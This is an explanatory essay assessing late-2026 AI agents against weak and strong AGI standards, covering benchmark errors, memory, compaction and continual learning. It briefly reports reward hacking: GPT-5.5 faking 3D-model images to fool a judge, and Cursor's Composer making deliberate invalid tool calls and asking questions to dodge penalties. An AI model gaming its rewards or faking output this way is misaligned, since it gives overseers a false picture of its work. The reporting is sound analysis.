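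Epoch AI's own test has the same limitation, but applies a standard that most workers would recognise. Staff gave the models tasks they do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results as they would a colleague's. In October 2026, Hong and colleagues reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), added those two newer models and found that none of six models met the standard for an employee, which a typical member of the public might not meet either.

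### When the test is wrong

Some recorded failures are the test's fault. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) used two AI models and two groups of human reviewers to review 150 attempts that five tests had marked as failures. They judged 15.3% of the verdicts wrong. In 10.7% of cases the agent had done the job but the checking program rejected it, and in 4.7% the task itself was broken. For OSWorld-Verified, 10 of 57 verdicts (17.5%) were judged wrong. One OSWorld task involved the computer's battery percentage, but the virtual machine had no battery.

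Such errors matter more as systems improve. If 3 of every 100 tasks are impossible, they account for 3 of the 88 failures of an agent that scores 12%, but 3 of the 14 failures of one that scores 86%. The short tasks that the best agents still "fail" probably include some that nobody could do or that the agents did correctly.

Tests can also pass work that should fail. Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, so their audit can't show how often this happens. OSWorld 2.0 gives the example of a request for the shortest walking route. If the checking program looks only at the places along the way, a driving route will pass. Using an AI model as the judge can add to the problem. On the Remote Labor Index, automatic judges that matched human verdicts on older models overrated Opus 4.8 by a factor of about 2.5 and GPT-5.5 by nearly 3. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a 3D model,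 which a judge could detect only by opening the model and inspecting its shape. OSWorld 2.0 limits this risk by leaving only 11.5% of the total score to AI judges.

### Reliability over many steps

An agent can get nearly every step right and still fail most jobs. If it succeeds at each step with probability *p* and any mistake ruins the result, it finishes a job of *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. For 20 steps at 98%, that is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. The last column of the table uses *n* = 318, the average number of tool calls Opus 4.7 made on OSWorld 2.0.

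| Success rate per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 318 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 67% | 13% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 4% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 73% |

In the run that averaged 318 calls, Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of the tasks. Under this formula, that completion rate would require a success rate of about 99.4% per call.

The formula is too simple in two ways. First, it assumes that mistakes are spread evenly, but they cluster, because an agent does well on some tasks and fails at several points in others. If Opus 4.8 had passed each of 27 checkpoints independently with a probability of 54.8%, it would have completed fewer than one task in ten million, but it completed one in five.

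The formula also leaves out error correction. People often mistype, open the wrong file or misread a date, but they usually notice. If an agent gets 98% of steps right and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes in time, its effective success rate per step is 99.8%, and its chance of finishing a 20-step job rises from 67% to 96%. The models in *OSWORLD 2.0* spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and repairing mistakes, so they had plenty of room to improve.

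Delegating a regular task also requires consistent results. On AA-AnalystAgent, a test with real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. It got each of the others wrong at least once, so its average score could be anywhere from 62.5% to 92.5%. It would reach 92.5%, an excellent score on an ordinary leaderboard, if it missed each of those questions only once. Even an agent that does a weekly job correctly 99% of the time has only a 59% chance of getting through a year without an error. Most people wouldn't manage an error-free year either, so agents should be compared with people on how often they make errors and how much damage those errors do before someone notices.

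### Minutes, hours and weeks

The best systems are close to the strong standard on tasks that take a few minutes. They score well above the human score on OSWorld, and some of their remaining failures are due to faults in the test. By late 2026 they had not clearly met the standard, because the agents tested in June still struggled with a few things that almost everyone can do, such as hitting a moving button, and no published score covers a live call.

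On tasks that take an hour or two, systems probably still do worse than an average person, though by less than their completion rates suggest. Those rates should be compared with what an ordinary person would finish after some training, which could be well below 100% when a single wrong field counts as failure. The strongest reason to think that systems are behind is that they make mistakes most people wouldn't, such as carrying on as before after seeing a message that changes the rules. However, the detailed evidence for this concerns models from before the summer, and OpenAI reports that Astra is better at taking in new requirements without dropping the original ones.

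There is hardly any evidence about how well AI can do the weeks-long computer work an average person does. In the most impressive long project, an engineer at Anthropic asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design an operating system, and the model coordinated more than 1,000 copies of itself and other helpers for eight days, writing and testing code around the clock. The result starts up on a laptop and has windows, a login screen and permanent file storage. Hardly anyone could do that, but it shows a different ability from the one needed to handle a team's expenses for a month. The project had one goal, set at the start, whereas someone handling expenses gets dozens of small requests from different people, many of which make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

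## How much memory does each version need?

A weak AGI needs enough memory to finish its current problem, while a strong AGI also has to use what it learned weeks earlier. For example, someone who handles a team's expenses has to keep a running total while adding up a claim and remember which receipts they have already checked that afternoon. At the end of the month, they also have to remember the missing invoice that a colleague promised at the beginning.

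*IFCMemoryBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that answer questions about digital models of buildings, distinguishes three kinds of memory. Working memory is what the agent is using for the current request, such as the instruction and the latest tool results. Short-term memory is the history of one session, and long-term memory lasts across sessions. In a language model, working memory and usually short-term memory have to fit in the context window, while the harness normally saves new long-term memories in files.

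### A reasoning test that depended on memory

A standard based on reasoning also requires memory, because nobody can reason about a problem for long without remembering the conclusions they have already reached. Performance on ARC-AGI-3, whose games require the player to work out the rules, turned out to depend heavily on this kind of memory. When OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% score in July 2026, it found that ARC Prize's standard harness was discarding much of what the model had worked out.

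After each move, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning about it. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to interpret the game from scratch each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A screen of 64 by 64 cells takes at least 4,096 characters, so the model could look back at no more than 42 screens. If it took more than 42 screens to reach the third level, it could no longer see the first, where each game introduces its basic rules.

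OpenAI reran the public games with two settings from its own products. One kept the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other, compaction, replaced the older part of a long conversation with a summary. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens (words or pieces of words). In one game, no leading model had passed the first level with the standard harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with the new settings. Both runs used the same weights, so the extra 25 points came entirely from what the model could remember.

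ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways in September. ARC Prize's standard harness let the model carry forward only the notes it wrote. The alternative, called the Provider Adapter, kept the model's private reasoning and used compaction. ARC Prize repeated the test at six settings of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
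|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting, so extra reasoning made almost no difference. With the standard harness, it changed the score by up to 45 points. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with the adapter and no reasoning beat Astra with the standard harness and maximum reasoning by 34 points. The adapter was also cheaper at every setting. On games that Astra solved with both at the same setting, the adapter runs were about 3.7 times faster and used about half as many tokens.

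Oddly, low reasoning effort did worse than none in the standard harness. This may be because a model with no private reasoning has to reason in visible text, which the harness can carry forward, while a model at low effort reasons a little in private and then loses the result. This is a guess, but it fits the rest of the table.

### Did the harness hide the ability or supply it?

OpenAI thinks the standard harness understated its models' abilities by discarding their reasoning after every move. It trains the models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and ChatGPT users get them in that form. The comparison with people supports this view, because the human testers could remember what they had thought on earlier moves. If someone with severe amnesia played a game badly because they kept forgetting its rules, we wouldn't conclude that they reasoned badly.

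ARC Prize also has a point that an AGI should manage with the standard harness, which provides all the necessary information and leaves the model to decide what to write down. A player who knows they are about to forget everything should note the rule they just discovered, and failing to do so is a kind of poor planning. Taking good notes seems to be a real ability, and some models are much better at it than others. Faisal reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without one, a gap of 48 points. The gap was 30 points for GPT-6.2 Astra and only about 17 for Claude Fable 5.2.

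For judging weak AGI, though, OpenAI's view is better. Keeping the reasoning adds nothing to the model, because it only leaves the model's own writing in the context window. Compaction does add something, since the software decides when to summarise, but the model typically writes the summary, so this too is a form of note-taking. The standard harness requires a skill that the human testers didn't need, because they could remember what they had been thinking.

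TNW objects that the 99.9% score belongs to an assembled system rather than the model on sale, though it also says that any developer can switch on the same features. A better objection is that allowing such features makes companies harder to compare. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had. If so, Claude Opus 5's lead in July would have looked larger than it was. Chollet accepted that different settings raise a "potential parity issue", but thought them tolerable if testers report the settings and the cost.

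Astra beat the average tester's score of 48% with either harness, but the choice of harness could matter for Gemini 4 Argon. It scored 49.8% with the standard harness, which is so close to 48% that a small error in OpenAI's estimate could change whether it beat the average tester.

### Working past the end of the window

A job that takes hours can produce more text than the context window holds. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task on OSWorld 2.0, and if each one added 3,000 tokens, the history would come to about 950,000 tokens. Developers used to drop the oldest messages. *Slipstream* (2026) explains that this often fails on long tasks, because a detail that looked incidental at the start may be needed at the end. Compaction is now the usual method, and harnesses often apply it well before the window is full, because models tend to do worse as the window fills.

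*CompactionRL* (2026) describes a typical version. When the remaining space falls below a set amount, the harness tells the model to summarise its work so far. The harness then starts a new context containing the summary and a short stretch of the most recent messages, copied word for word. How well the model continues from there depends on how good the summary is.

A model writing the summary has to predict what will matter later. A model helping with a house move might keep the date and the budget but leave out that the lift is out of order until Friday, which matters only when the removal company asks when to come. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that the model can't detect such an error from the summary alone.

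*You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a task on which compaction is bound to fail. An agent tosses a coin repeatedly and may later need the result of any toss. There are 2ⁿ possible sequences of *n* tosses, but a summary of limited length can take only a limited number of forms. Once the sequences outnumber the possible summaries, at least two sequences must share a summary, and the agent can't tell from it which one occurred. The remedy is to save every message outside the context window and let the agent look up the toss it needs.

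Most real tasks aren't like this. Belcak and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol six sets of long tasks, including programming, research and customer service, and forced them to compact their history at lower and lower limits. Scores changed by between −3.7 and +5.6 percentage points compared with keeping the full history. These figures slightly understate the risk of compaction, because many of the tasks were in fact short. The median GPT-5.6 Sol run on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repairs, used only 18,000 tokens, so it would not have triggered compaction at the higher limits.

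A more extreme version of the experiment avoids this problem. Belcak and colleagues made the models compact their context after every action, so the largest context in a typical run was 7,000 to 9,000 tokens. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.5's score rose from 70.0% to 70.2%, while GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 84.4% to 82.4%. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Opus 4.5 gained 4.6 points and GPT-5.6 Sol lost 3.3.

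This is consistent with OpenAI's finding, because the two experiments preserved different information. Both deleted the model's thinking after each action, but Belcak and colleagues had the model update a written description of the task's state each time, so its conclusions carried over even though the conversation didn't. Software repairs also preserve part of their history, because unfinished changes remain in the files. The screen of an ARC-AGI-3 game shows where everything is, but not which rules the player has discovered.

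### Remembering for weeks

Even the largest context windows fill up within weeks of ordinary work. An office worker who reads for four hours a day at 240 words a minute reads 240 × 60 × 4 = 57,600 words a day. Belcak and colleagues allow about 1.33 tokens for each English word, which makes about 77,000 tokens a day. A window of a million tokens, roughly the size of GPT-5.6 Sol's, would be full after 13 working days. Opus 4.5's window of 200,000 tokens would fill up on the third day. A year of 230 working days comes to 17.6 million tokens, not counting screenshots or anything the system itself writes.

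A strong AGI doesn't need a window that large, because people forget most of what they read. Most office workers couldn't repeat a page they read 13 days ago, but they would probably remember that a supplier had raised its prices. If a system reduced each day's reading to a twentieth of its length, a million tokens would hold about 260 days, or a full working year. Space is therefore a smaller problem than choosing what to keep and finding it again. Systems have three main ways of doing this.

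| Method | What the system keeps | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Compaction | A summary of earlier work | The summary leaves out a detail that matters later |
| Note files | Facts and rules that the model chose to write down | The model never made the note, or the note is out of date |
| Search over a full record | Every message, action and result | The model doesn't look, or looks for the wrong thing |

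Compaction is the riskiest over long periods, because each new summary partly summarises the one before. Suppose a system compacts twice a day, and a minor detail has a 95% chance of surviving each time. After two working weeks, or 20 compactions, the chance that it has survived is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

A note file avoids this repeated rewriting until it becomes too long to use. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an agent that condensed 2,416 memory entries into 106, so some useful details were probably lost. The paper also notes that an agent can't run a rule written in prose, such as "the red door opens after two turns", to check it against the recorded history. The agent wrote other rules as small programs, which it could test on earlier moves to find mistakes. ARC Prize saw GPT-6 Astra do much the same in a maze game when it had tools for running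 code. Astra wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and moving guards, and another to compare its predictions with what happened.

The remaining method is to keep everything. Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *PRO-LONG* that memory systems usually face a trade-off, because saving less makes things easier to find but may discard details whose importance is clear only in hindsight. Their harness logs every observation, action and outcome, and the model writes code to search the log. A model can search millions of tokens this way while reading only a few thousand.

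Fox and colleagues compared this with the same agent without the log, which could still make its own notes and save screens to files, and relied heavily on doing so. The log raised scores on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by an average of 18 points, while extra tools for writing notes added little. The gains were clearest in games where the player can't tell from the current screen how the game works. In one, the player can rewind time to create a "ghost" that retraces the player's earlier path, and has to use these ghosts to hold switches open. The player needs to remember the path to know where the ghost will go.

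The log also helped from one attempt to the next. In NetHack, a dungeon game in which death is permanent, an agent played five games in a row under the same starting conditions and kept its log throughout. Its scores were up to 2.2 times those of the agent without a log. This is evidence that a stored record can help a system do better next time, as well as answer questions about the past. The evidence is limited, though, because five attempts at the same dungeon are much more alike than five weeks of office work.

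### Are notes a substitute for memory?

Hendrycks and colleagues call huge context windows and search tools "capability contortions" and don't count them as real long-term memory. They argue that large windows take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and don't scale to tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. They accept that search can retrieve facts, but don't think it can replace the integrated memory that real learning requires.

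They are right about large windows. Besides the limit of 13 days, Belcak and colleagues found that running three open models with a window of 256,000 tokens cost 3.6 to 7 times as much per generated token as with 16,000. Large windows also often work badly. On seven tests with long documents, GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 1 and 31 points higher when it searched the documents in files than when it had all the text in its window. *RPMem* (2026) reports that a trained memory, which carries information about a user between sessions, scored 6 to 20 points higher with five different models than the better of full history and no history.

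The case against search is much weaker, because people rely on it too. An office worker who needs to know what a client agreed to in March will usually search their inbox, and nobody calls this an illusion of competence. Some of Hendrycks and colleagues' sample questions are about things people write down because they expect to forget them, such as a grocery list. Hendrycks and colleagues also object that search hides the lack of a persistent, updatable store of private interactions, but a complete, searchable record of a system's conversations is such a store.

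The comparison with people has limits, because people often remember things without deciding to look for them. Suppose a user mentions that their sister keeps kosher, and three weeks later asks the system to book a restaurant for the family. A friend would probably remember the sister's diet at once. A system with a perfect record of the conversation might never search it, and a search for "restaurant" or "family" might not find the remark. Hendrycks and colleagues test for this when they require a system to apply a user's preferences "consistently and unprompted", which it can't do with storage alone.

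A stored fact can also go out of date. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) introduces a test in which systems have to combine information from several conversations while ignoring whatever the user has since corrected. Most memory tests consist only of questions, but *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) checks what the agent does. If a customer had changed their address, for example, the agent would have to send the parcel to the new one, not just state it when asked. This is much closer to what strong AGI requires.

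Memory tests vary widely in how much history they cover. *When Does Memory Help?* reports that LongMemEval's conversation histories are about 115,000 tokens long, or a day and a half of office reading at the rate above. BEAM's go up to 10 million tokens, or about six months of reading. A good score on LongMemEval is therefore weak evidence that a system could do a job for a month.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) comes closer to a real job. It has 120 sequences of five work assignments, in which later assignments build on earlier ones. The model's weights stay fixed, but the agent keeps its notes and reusable skills. The agent must pass each assignment to reach the next, and in the more generous version it gets feedback and a second try. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, passed 47.7% of all 600 assignments and finished 23.3% of the sequences.

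These figures understate how well the agent does on each assignment, because an agent that fails the second also gets no credit for the third, fourth and fifth. If it had the same chance *p* of passing each assignment it reached, then *p*⁵ = 0.233 gives *p* ≈ 0.75. It would pass (0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ + 0.75⁴ + 0.75⁵)/5, or about 46% of all assignments, which is close to the actual 47.7%. So the result is roughly what one would expect if the agent passed three in four of the assignments it reached, whether early or late. There is no obvious sign that it gets much worse as it has more to remember, or that it improves with experience.

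That still doesn't measure how good the agent's memory is. Later assignments may be harder, which could hide a benefit from experience. Many failures may also have nothing to do with memory, since these are professional tasks that the average person would fail too. Repeating the later assignments after deleting the agent's notes would show how much the notes had helped.

### What weak and strong AGI each need

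A weak AGI must keep its conclusions in working memory until it has solved the problem, either by leaving its reasoning in its context window or by summarising it. It doesn't have to remember the problem the next day. The best models of late 2026 have enough working memory. Testers who delete a model's reasoning between steps will tend to underestimate the model's ability.

A strong AGI must also remember promises, preferences and corrections for weeks, about as reliably as an average person who has a calendar and a searchable inbox. It has to notice when old facts matter and recognize when they are no longer true. The memories can be stored anywhere under this definition, so a system that used notes and a stored record would qualify, as would one that changed its weights. Current systems can store far more than any person remembers, but there is little evidence that they recall the right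 fact at the right time over several weeks. The obvious test would be to give an AI system and a group of ordinary office workers the same month of expense claims and count how many promises each forgot, but nobody seems to have run it.

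## Does either version have to learn while it works?

Someone who takes over a small firm's invoices usually does it badly in the first week. They pay one bill twice, record a van repair as stationery, and delay an urgent payment over a misspelt address. By the sixth month, they work twice as fast and make few serious mistakes. Part of the improvement is memory, such as knowing that the timber supplier charges in euros. The rest is skill, since they have learned which discrepancies deserve a phone call and can often tell that an invoice is wrong before working out why.

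A system could remember every invoice it had ever seen and still make the same kinds of mistake in June as in January. To match the clerk, it would also have to turn its memories into better work. This is online learning, more often called continual learning, and it doesn't have to involve the weights. *Continual Learning Exam* describes a system as a set of weights *θ* and a stored state *s*, which includes its notes and any procedures it has saved. Experience *e* changes one or both:

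(*θ*ₙ₊₁, *s*ₙ₊₁) = *U*ₙ(*θ*ₙ, *s*ₙ, *e*ₙ)

Here *U* is whatever process does the updating, and *n* counts the updates. If the weights are fixed, *θ* never changes and everything the system learns has to go into *s*.

### What fixed weights can match

The simplest way for such a model to improve is in-context learning. If a manager corrects ten invoices and the corrections stay in the context window, the model can often get the eleventh right. It can also save lessons in its notes, either as instructions, such as "check the delivery note before approving a timber bill", or as programs. Engineers call these saved instructions and programs "skills".

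| What the clerk has learned by the sixth month | What a model with fixed weights could do instead |
|---|---|
| The timber supplier charges in euros | Look it up in its notes |
| Bills over £5,000 need two signatures | Follow a saved instruction |
| How to spot a bill the firm has already paid | Run a program that compares each bill with all earlier ones |
| Which discrepancies deserve a phone call | Compare the bill with past cases, if it finds the right ones |
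| When an invoice "looks wrong" | Perhaps the same, but nobody may have written down what gives it away |

The model should do at least as well as the clerk on the first three rows, and its duplicate-checking program wouldn't lose accuracy through fatigue. The last two are harder, because the clerk's judgement comes from hundreds of cases and the clerk couldn't fully explain it. Invoice work involves few new concepts, which helps the model. Its training already covers what a credit note is and why a firm might dispute one, so it needs to learn only how this firm does things. Fixed weights would be a greater handicap in a new field of science, where each idea depends on several others that are also new to the model.

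Written lessons can also do harm when the model applies them to the wrong tasks. For example, a model that learns to query every round-number bill because one supplier pads its estimates might start querying the rent. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) measured this effect in agents that repaired several recurring kinds of faulty code. An agent that retrieved only the lessons for its current kind of task scored 0.063 higher on average than one that applied all its lessons to every task. It scored 0.055 higher than an agent that never saved any lessons, so applying every lesson to every task was slightly worse than saving none.

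### Training on the job

The alternative is to train the model on the firm's invoices, so that the lessons go into its weights. Adjusting all the weights is expensive, so developers often train a small add-on instead. The best-known method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Much of a language model consists of large grids of weights, and a grid *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million of them. LoRA leaves *W* alone and trains two thin grids, *B* with 4,096 rows and 8 columns and *A* with 8 rows and 4,096 columns. The model then uses

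*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

*B* and *A* together contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many as *W*. A provider could keep a separate set of these add-ons for each firm and load it when that firm's invoices arrive.

Test-time training updates the model during a task, using exercises made from the task's own material. For example, the software could hide part of each invoice and train the model to predict the hidden part, so a manager doesn't have to mark its answers. This is continual learning only if the system keeps the changes for later work.

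Training a model on something new can damage what it could already do. Researchers described this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. It can happen even in a model with two weights. Suppose the model predicts how many days a bill takes to approve by adding one weight if the bill is foreign and another if it is large. Both weights are 1, so it correctly predicts two days for large foreign bills. A developer then trains it only on small foreign bills, which take three days. The first weight rises to 3, and the second stays at 1 because none of the new examples involves it. The model now predicts four days for large foreign bills, although they still take two.

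Weights of 3 and −1 would have let the model fit both facts perfectly. Training would have produced those weights if the developer had mixed some of the old bills with the new ones, a remedy called replay. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes two other approaches, limiting changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks and adding new capacity for new skills. It also covers Nested Learning, a Google design in which some parts of the model change quickly and others slowly.

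Sources disagree about how serious a problem forgetting still is. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* states that forgetting is as inevitable in modern language models as it was in the tiny networks of 35 years ago. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay by an AI researcher, argues that large models trained on a lot of data forget much less. The essay has the better case, because developers train these models in successive stages on very different material, which wouldn't work if each stage wiped out the one before. According to the essay, the remaining weakness is that language models don't reliably use what they have learned to learn new things faster, as a mathematician does after learning hundreds of concepts.

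### One model, many firms

A provider that trained a single model on all its customers' work would have problems even if the model forgot nothing. If one firm pays invoices on receipt and another waits thirty days, what the model learned at the first would be wrong at the second. The model might also reveal one customer's bank details to another. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, adds that businesses trust models partly because the weights don't change, so whatever worked yesterday should work today. A model that behaved differently for each user would be harder to secure and check.

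Separate add-ons for each firm would avoid most of these problems, but the provider would have to train, store and test thousands of them. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* mentions that combining notes with training is limited in practice by the cost and technical difficulty of updating weights frequently, or differently for each user.

The clearest example of a deployed model that learns from use is Composer, a programming model from Cursor, which makes a code editor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) explains how the company updates the model as often as every five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions and converts users' reactions into rewards, for example by checking whether they keep the model's edits. It then adjusts all the model's weights, tests the new version for lost abilities, and releases it.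 In a comparison on real users, they kept the model's edits 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

Composer also learned to game its rewards. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model made an invalid request to use a tool, so Composer began making invalid requests on purpose to avoid the penalty on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it avoided risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor fixed both problems.

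Composer does learn, but differently from the clerk. It improves for the average user, and Cursor was still only exploring versions for particular organisations. It also needs far more data than the clerk does. The office worker whose reading filled a million-token window in 13 days would take about 57 years to read a billion tokens, and Cursor uses billions in each update. Cursor describes its approach as unusual because most other providers release a new model only every few months.

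### Patel's case against the AI employee

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) gave the best-known argument that this gap keeps AI from replacing workers. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. He rated them "5/10" at these jobs, which he found impressive, but he still hired people because people got better. His editors noticed small things, such as what the audience liked, and changed how they worked. Patel could rewrite a model's instructions, but this never produced the same kind of improvement.

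Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try only once. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes instructions for the next student, who has never played either. However good the instructions become, no student will learn to play from them. Patel did see models improve within a session. After he rewrote several bad paragraphs of an essay, the model's suggestions for the next one became useful, but that understanding disappeared when the session ended. Summaries didn't preserve it well. Claude Code sometimes undid an improvement because its summary omitted the reason for it.

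Patel concluded from this that if AI progress had stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic had told him that white-collar work would be automated within five years even in that case. Patel gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, and that by 2032 it could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

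The saxophone analogy fits some jobs better than others. A clerk can learn from written instructions which bills need two signatures much more easily than a musician can learn breath and lip pressure that way. Patel thinks summaries work better in software engineering, where much of the work is already text. Processing invoices is closer to software engineering than to playing the saxophone, though a clerk's sense that something looks wrong is a little like a musician's ear.

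Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of the essay but objected that training with rewards could work much like the way people learn on the job. A person notices that something went well or badly and adjusts. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but Greenblatt considered these differences of degree, and both were shrinking. He also thought that ordinary fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) would probably solve Patel's podcast problems, but that nobody had yet made it easy to use.

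An *AI 2027* author suggested that developers could retrain models every week, and later every day, on data from the job. This could suit the clerk well. Judgement about invoices takes months to develop, so a day's delay would hardly matter, and the model could rely on notes until the next training run. But the job provides few examples. A firm that receives 40 invoices a week provides about a thousand in six months, and the manager comments on only a few of them.

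The other common reply is that long context windows will make retraining unnecessary. Patel describes and rejects this argument in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. If new employees need six months to become useful, the argument goes, a developer could fit those six months into the window. At the office worker's reading speed, six months is about 8.8 million tokens, nearly nine times the window of GPT-5.6 Sol.

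Patel's two main objections are that models trained on short tasks may not learn well over very long ones, and that a provider can't keep adding the experience of millions of users to a context window. He therefore thinks lasting lessons have to go back into the weights, where compressing them also helps a model generalise. The second objection matters to a laboratory that wants one model to learn every job in the economy, but it doesn't count against strong AGI, which only has to match an average person learning one job at one firm. Experiments would have to show whether models can learn well over six months of context.

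### Do AI systems get better with practice?

The better experiments allow for differences in difficulty by running the same system twice on the same tasks, once with its earlier experience and once starting afresh. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, did this in six areas, including sales forecasting and poker, and calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

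If a system scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it, it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history kept in the context window, gained 25.4%. The same model gained 18.2% when it kept a notepad instead. None of the systems built to manage memory clearly beat keeping the full history.

One of the tasks is much like starting an office job. The agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic table names, in which some prices are in cents and others in dollars. It scores higher when it needs fewer searches. Halfway through, someone reorganises the database, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. Agents often kept mistaken early beliefs even after feedback showed their answers were wrong.

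The 25% shows that the models learned something, but not how far they are behind people, because it is a share of the distance to a perfect score, which no person would reach either. In *ContinualSkillBench*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found that models learned over sequences of 100 tasks in law, finance, healthcare, mathematics and office work. Experience helped in 14 of 15 combinations of model and subject. In a further test with two models and three subjects, experience raised the average score from 0.47 to 0.58. The average was the same whether the agents wrote and maintained a library of skills or just kept the earlier tasks and feedback in view.

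Some of this gain may come from learning what the grader accepts. In healthcare, GPT-5.3-Codex's score rose from 0.32 to 0.86 on questions that required an exact answer, but only from 0.40 to 0.52 on open-ended ones. Learning this is still useful, much as a new clerk spends the first weeks finding out how the boss likes things done, but it isn't the same as better judgement.

Experience also seems to improve agents' speed more than their final results. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave five agents a series of related data-analysis problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. A quarter of the way through, agents with experience led those without it by an average of 24 points out of 100. At the deadline the lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents still scored higher with experience. Part of the early lead arose because agents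 scored zero until they submitted a working solution, which experienced agents did sooner. The final solutions from Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were, if anything, slightly worse with experience.

A clerk who became faster but no more accurate would have learned only part of the job. But the experiment may understate how much experience helps with invoices. An agent without experience had half an hour to try things and test the results, so it could rediscover what the experienced agent already knew. An agent processing an invoice often gets no second attempt, because the money has already been sent.

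None of these three experiments updated the model's weights. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) updated them during use and compared the results with in-context learning. The updated model carried more over to later scenarios and forgot less than it did with in-context learning alone. Replaying old experience was critical to learning from few examples. The paper tested only one task, so the result is promising but not general.

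Forecasts about continual learning have varied widely. According to Transformer, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem was easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Patel expected laboratories to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but thought human-level learning might take another five to ten years. With a few weeks of 2026 left, Douglas's prediction looks too optimistic, since none of the largest laboratories seems to have announced a general model whose weights change as each customer uses it. *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, a 2026 commentary, describes continual learning as still relying on text files and harnesses, which often bring up the wrong memory. For example, Claude might end an answer about fruit flies by relating it to the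 user's job search.

### What each standard requires

Weak AGI has to adapt within a problem. A system meets this requirement if it can work out the rules of a new game in fifty moves, drop a theory when the evidence goes against it, and win, even if it remembers nothing the next day. Working as a clerk, such a system could reason sensibly about each invoice, but it would start each morning without anything it had learned on the job.

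Strong AGI has to make lasting improvements wherever average people improve with practice, unless it already performs as well as an experienced person. For example, it may already spot duplicate bills as well as an experienced clerk. But earlier training can't cover how a particular firm's suppliers behave or what its manager worries about, so it has to learn those things at work. It only has to improve as much as the average clerk, who improves quickly for some months and then levels off.

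As with memory, the learning can take place anywhere in the system. Nightly retraining would count if it were automatic. How much help the system needs matters more. Lenthall-Cleary accepted that a strong AGI may be given the same training as a person, which for a clerk means a short explanation, some corrections and a few months of practice. A system that needed engineers to build a special training programme for each firm, or a billion tokens of other people's invoices, would be getting help that the clerk didn't have.

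By this standard, the systems of 2026 could probably learn the firm's facts and written rules faster than a person would. The evidence is much weaker that they could learn the judgement a clerk develops between the first week and the sixth month. Agents improve with experience, but sometimes they only get faster, and they can repeat early mistakes or apply a lesson where it doesn't belong. The tests also cover at most about a hundred tasks in a row, which a busy clerk would finish in a few weeks.

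## How much seeing, hearing and speed does each version need?

Blind and deaf people reason as well as people who can see and hear, so neither sight nor hearing is necessary for reasoning. Speed isn't necessary either, since someone may take an hour to solve a puzzle and still get it right. A weak AGI could therefore be blind, deaf and slow. A strong AGI would need sight, hearing and speed because much of what people do on computers involves seeing the screen, hearing callers and replying promptly. GPT-5's low scores for vision, hearing and speed in 2025 suggest that it would have fallen short of strong AGI even with a perfect memory.

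### How an agent perceives a computer

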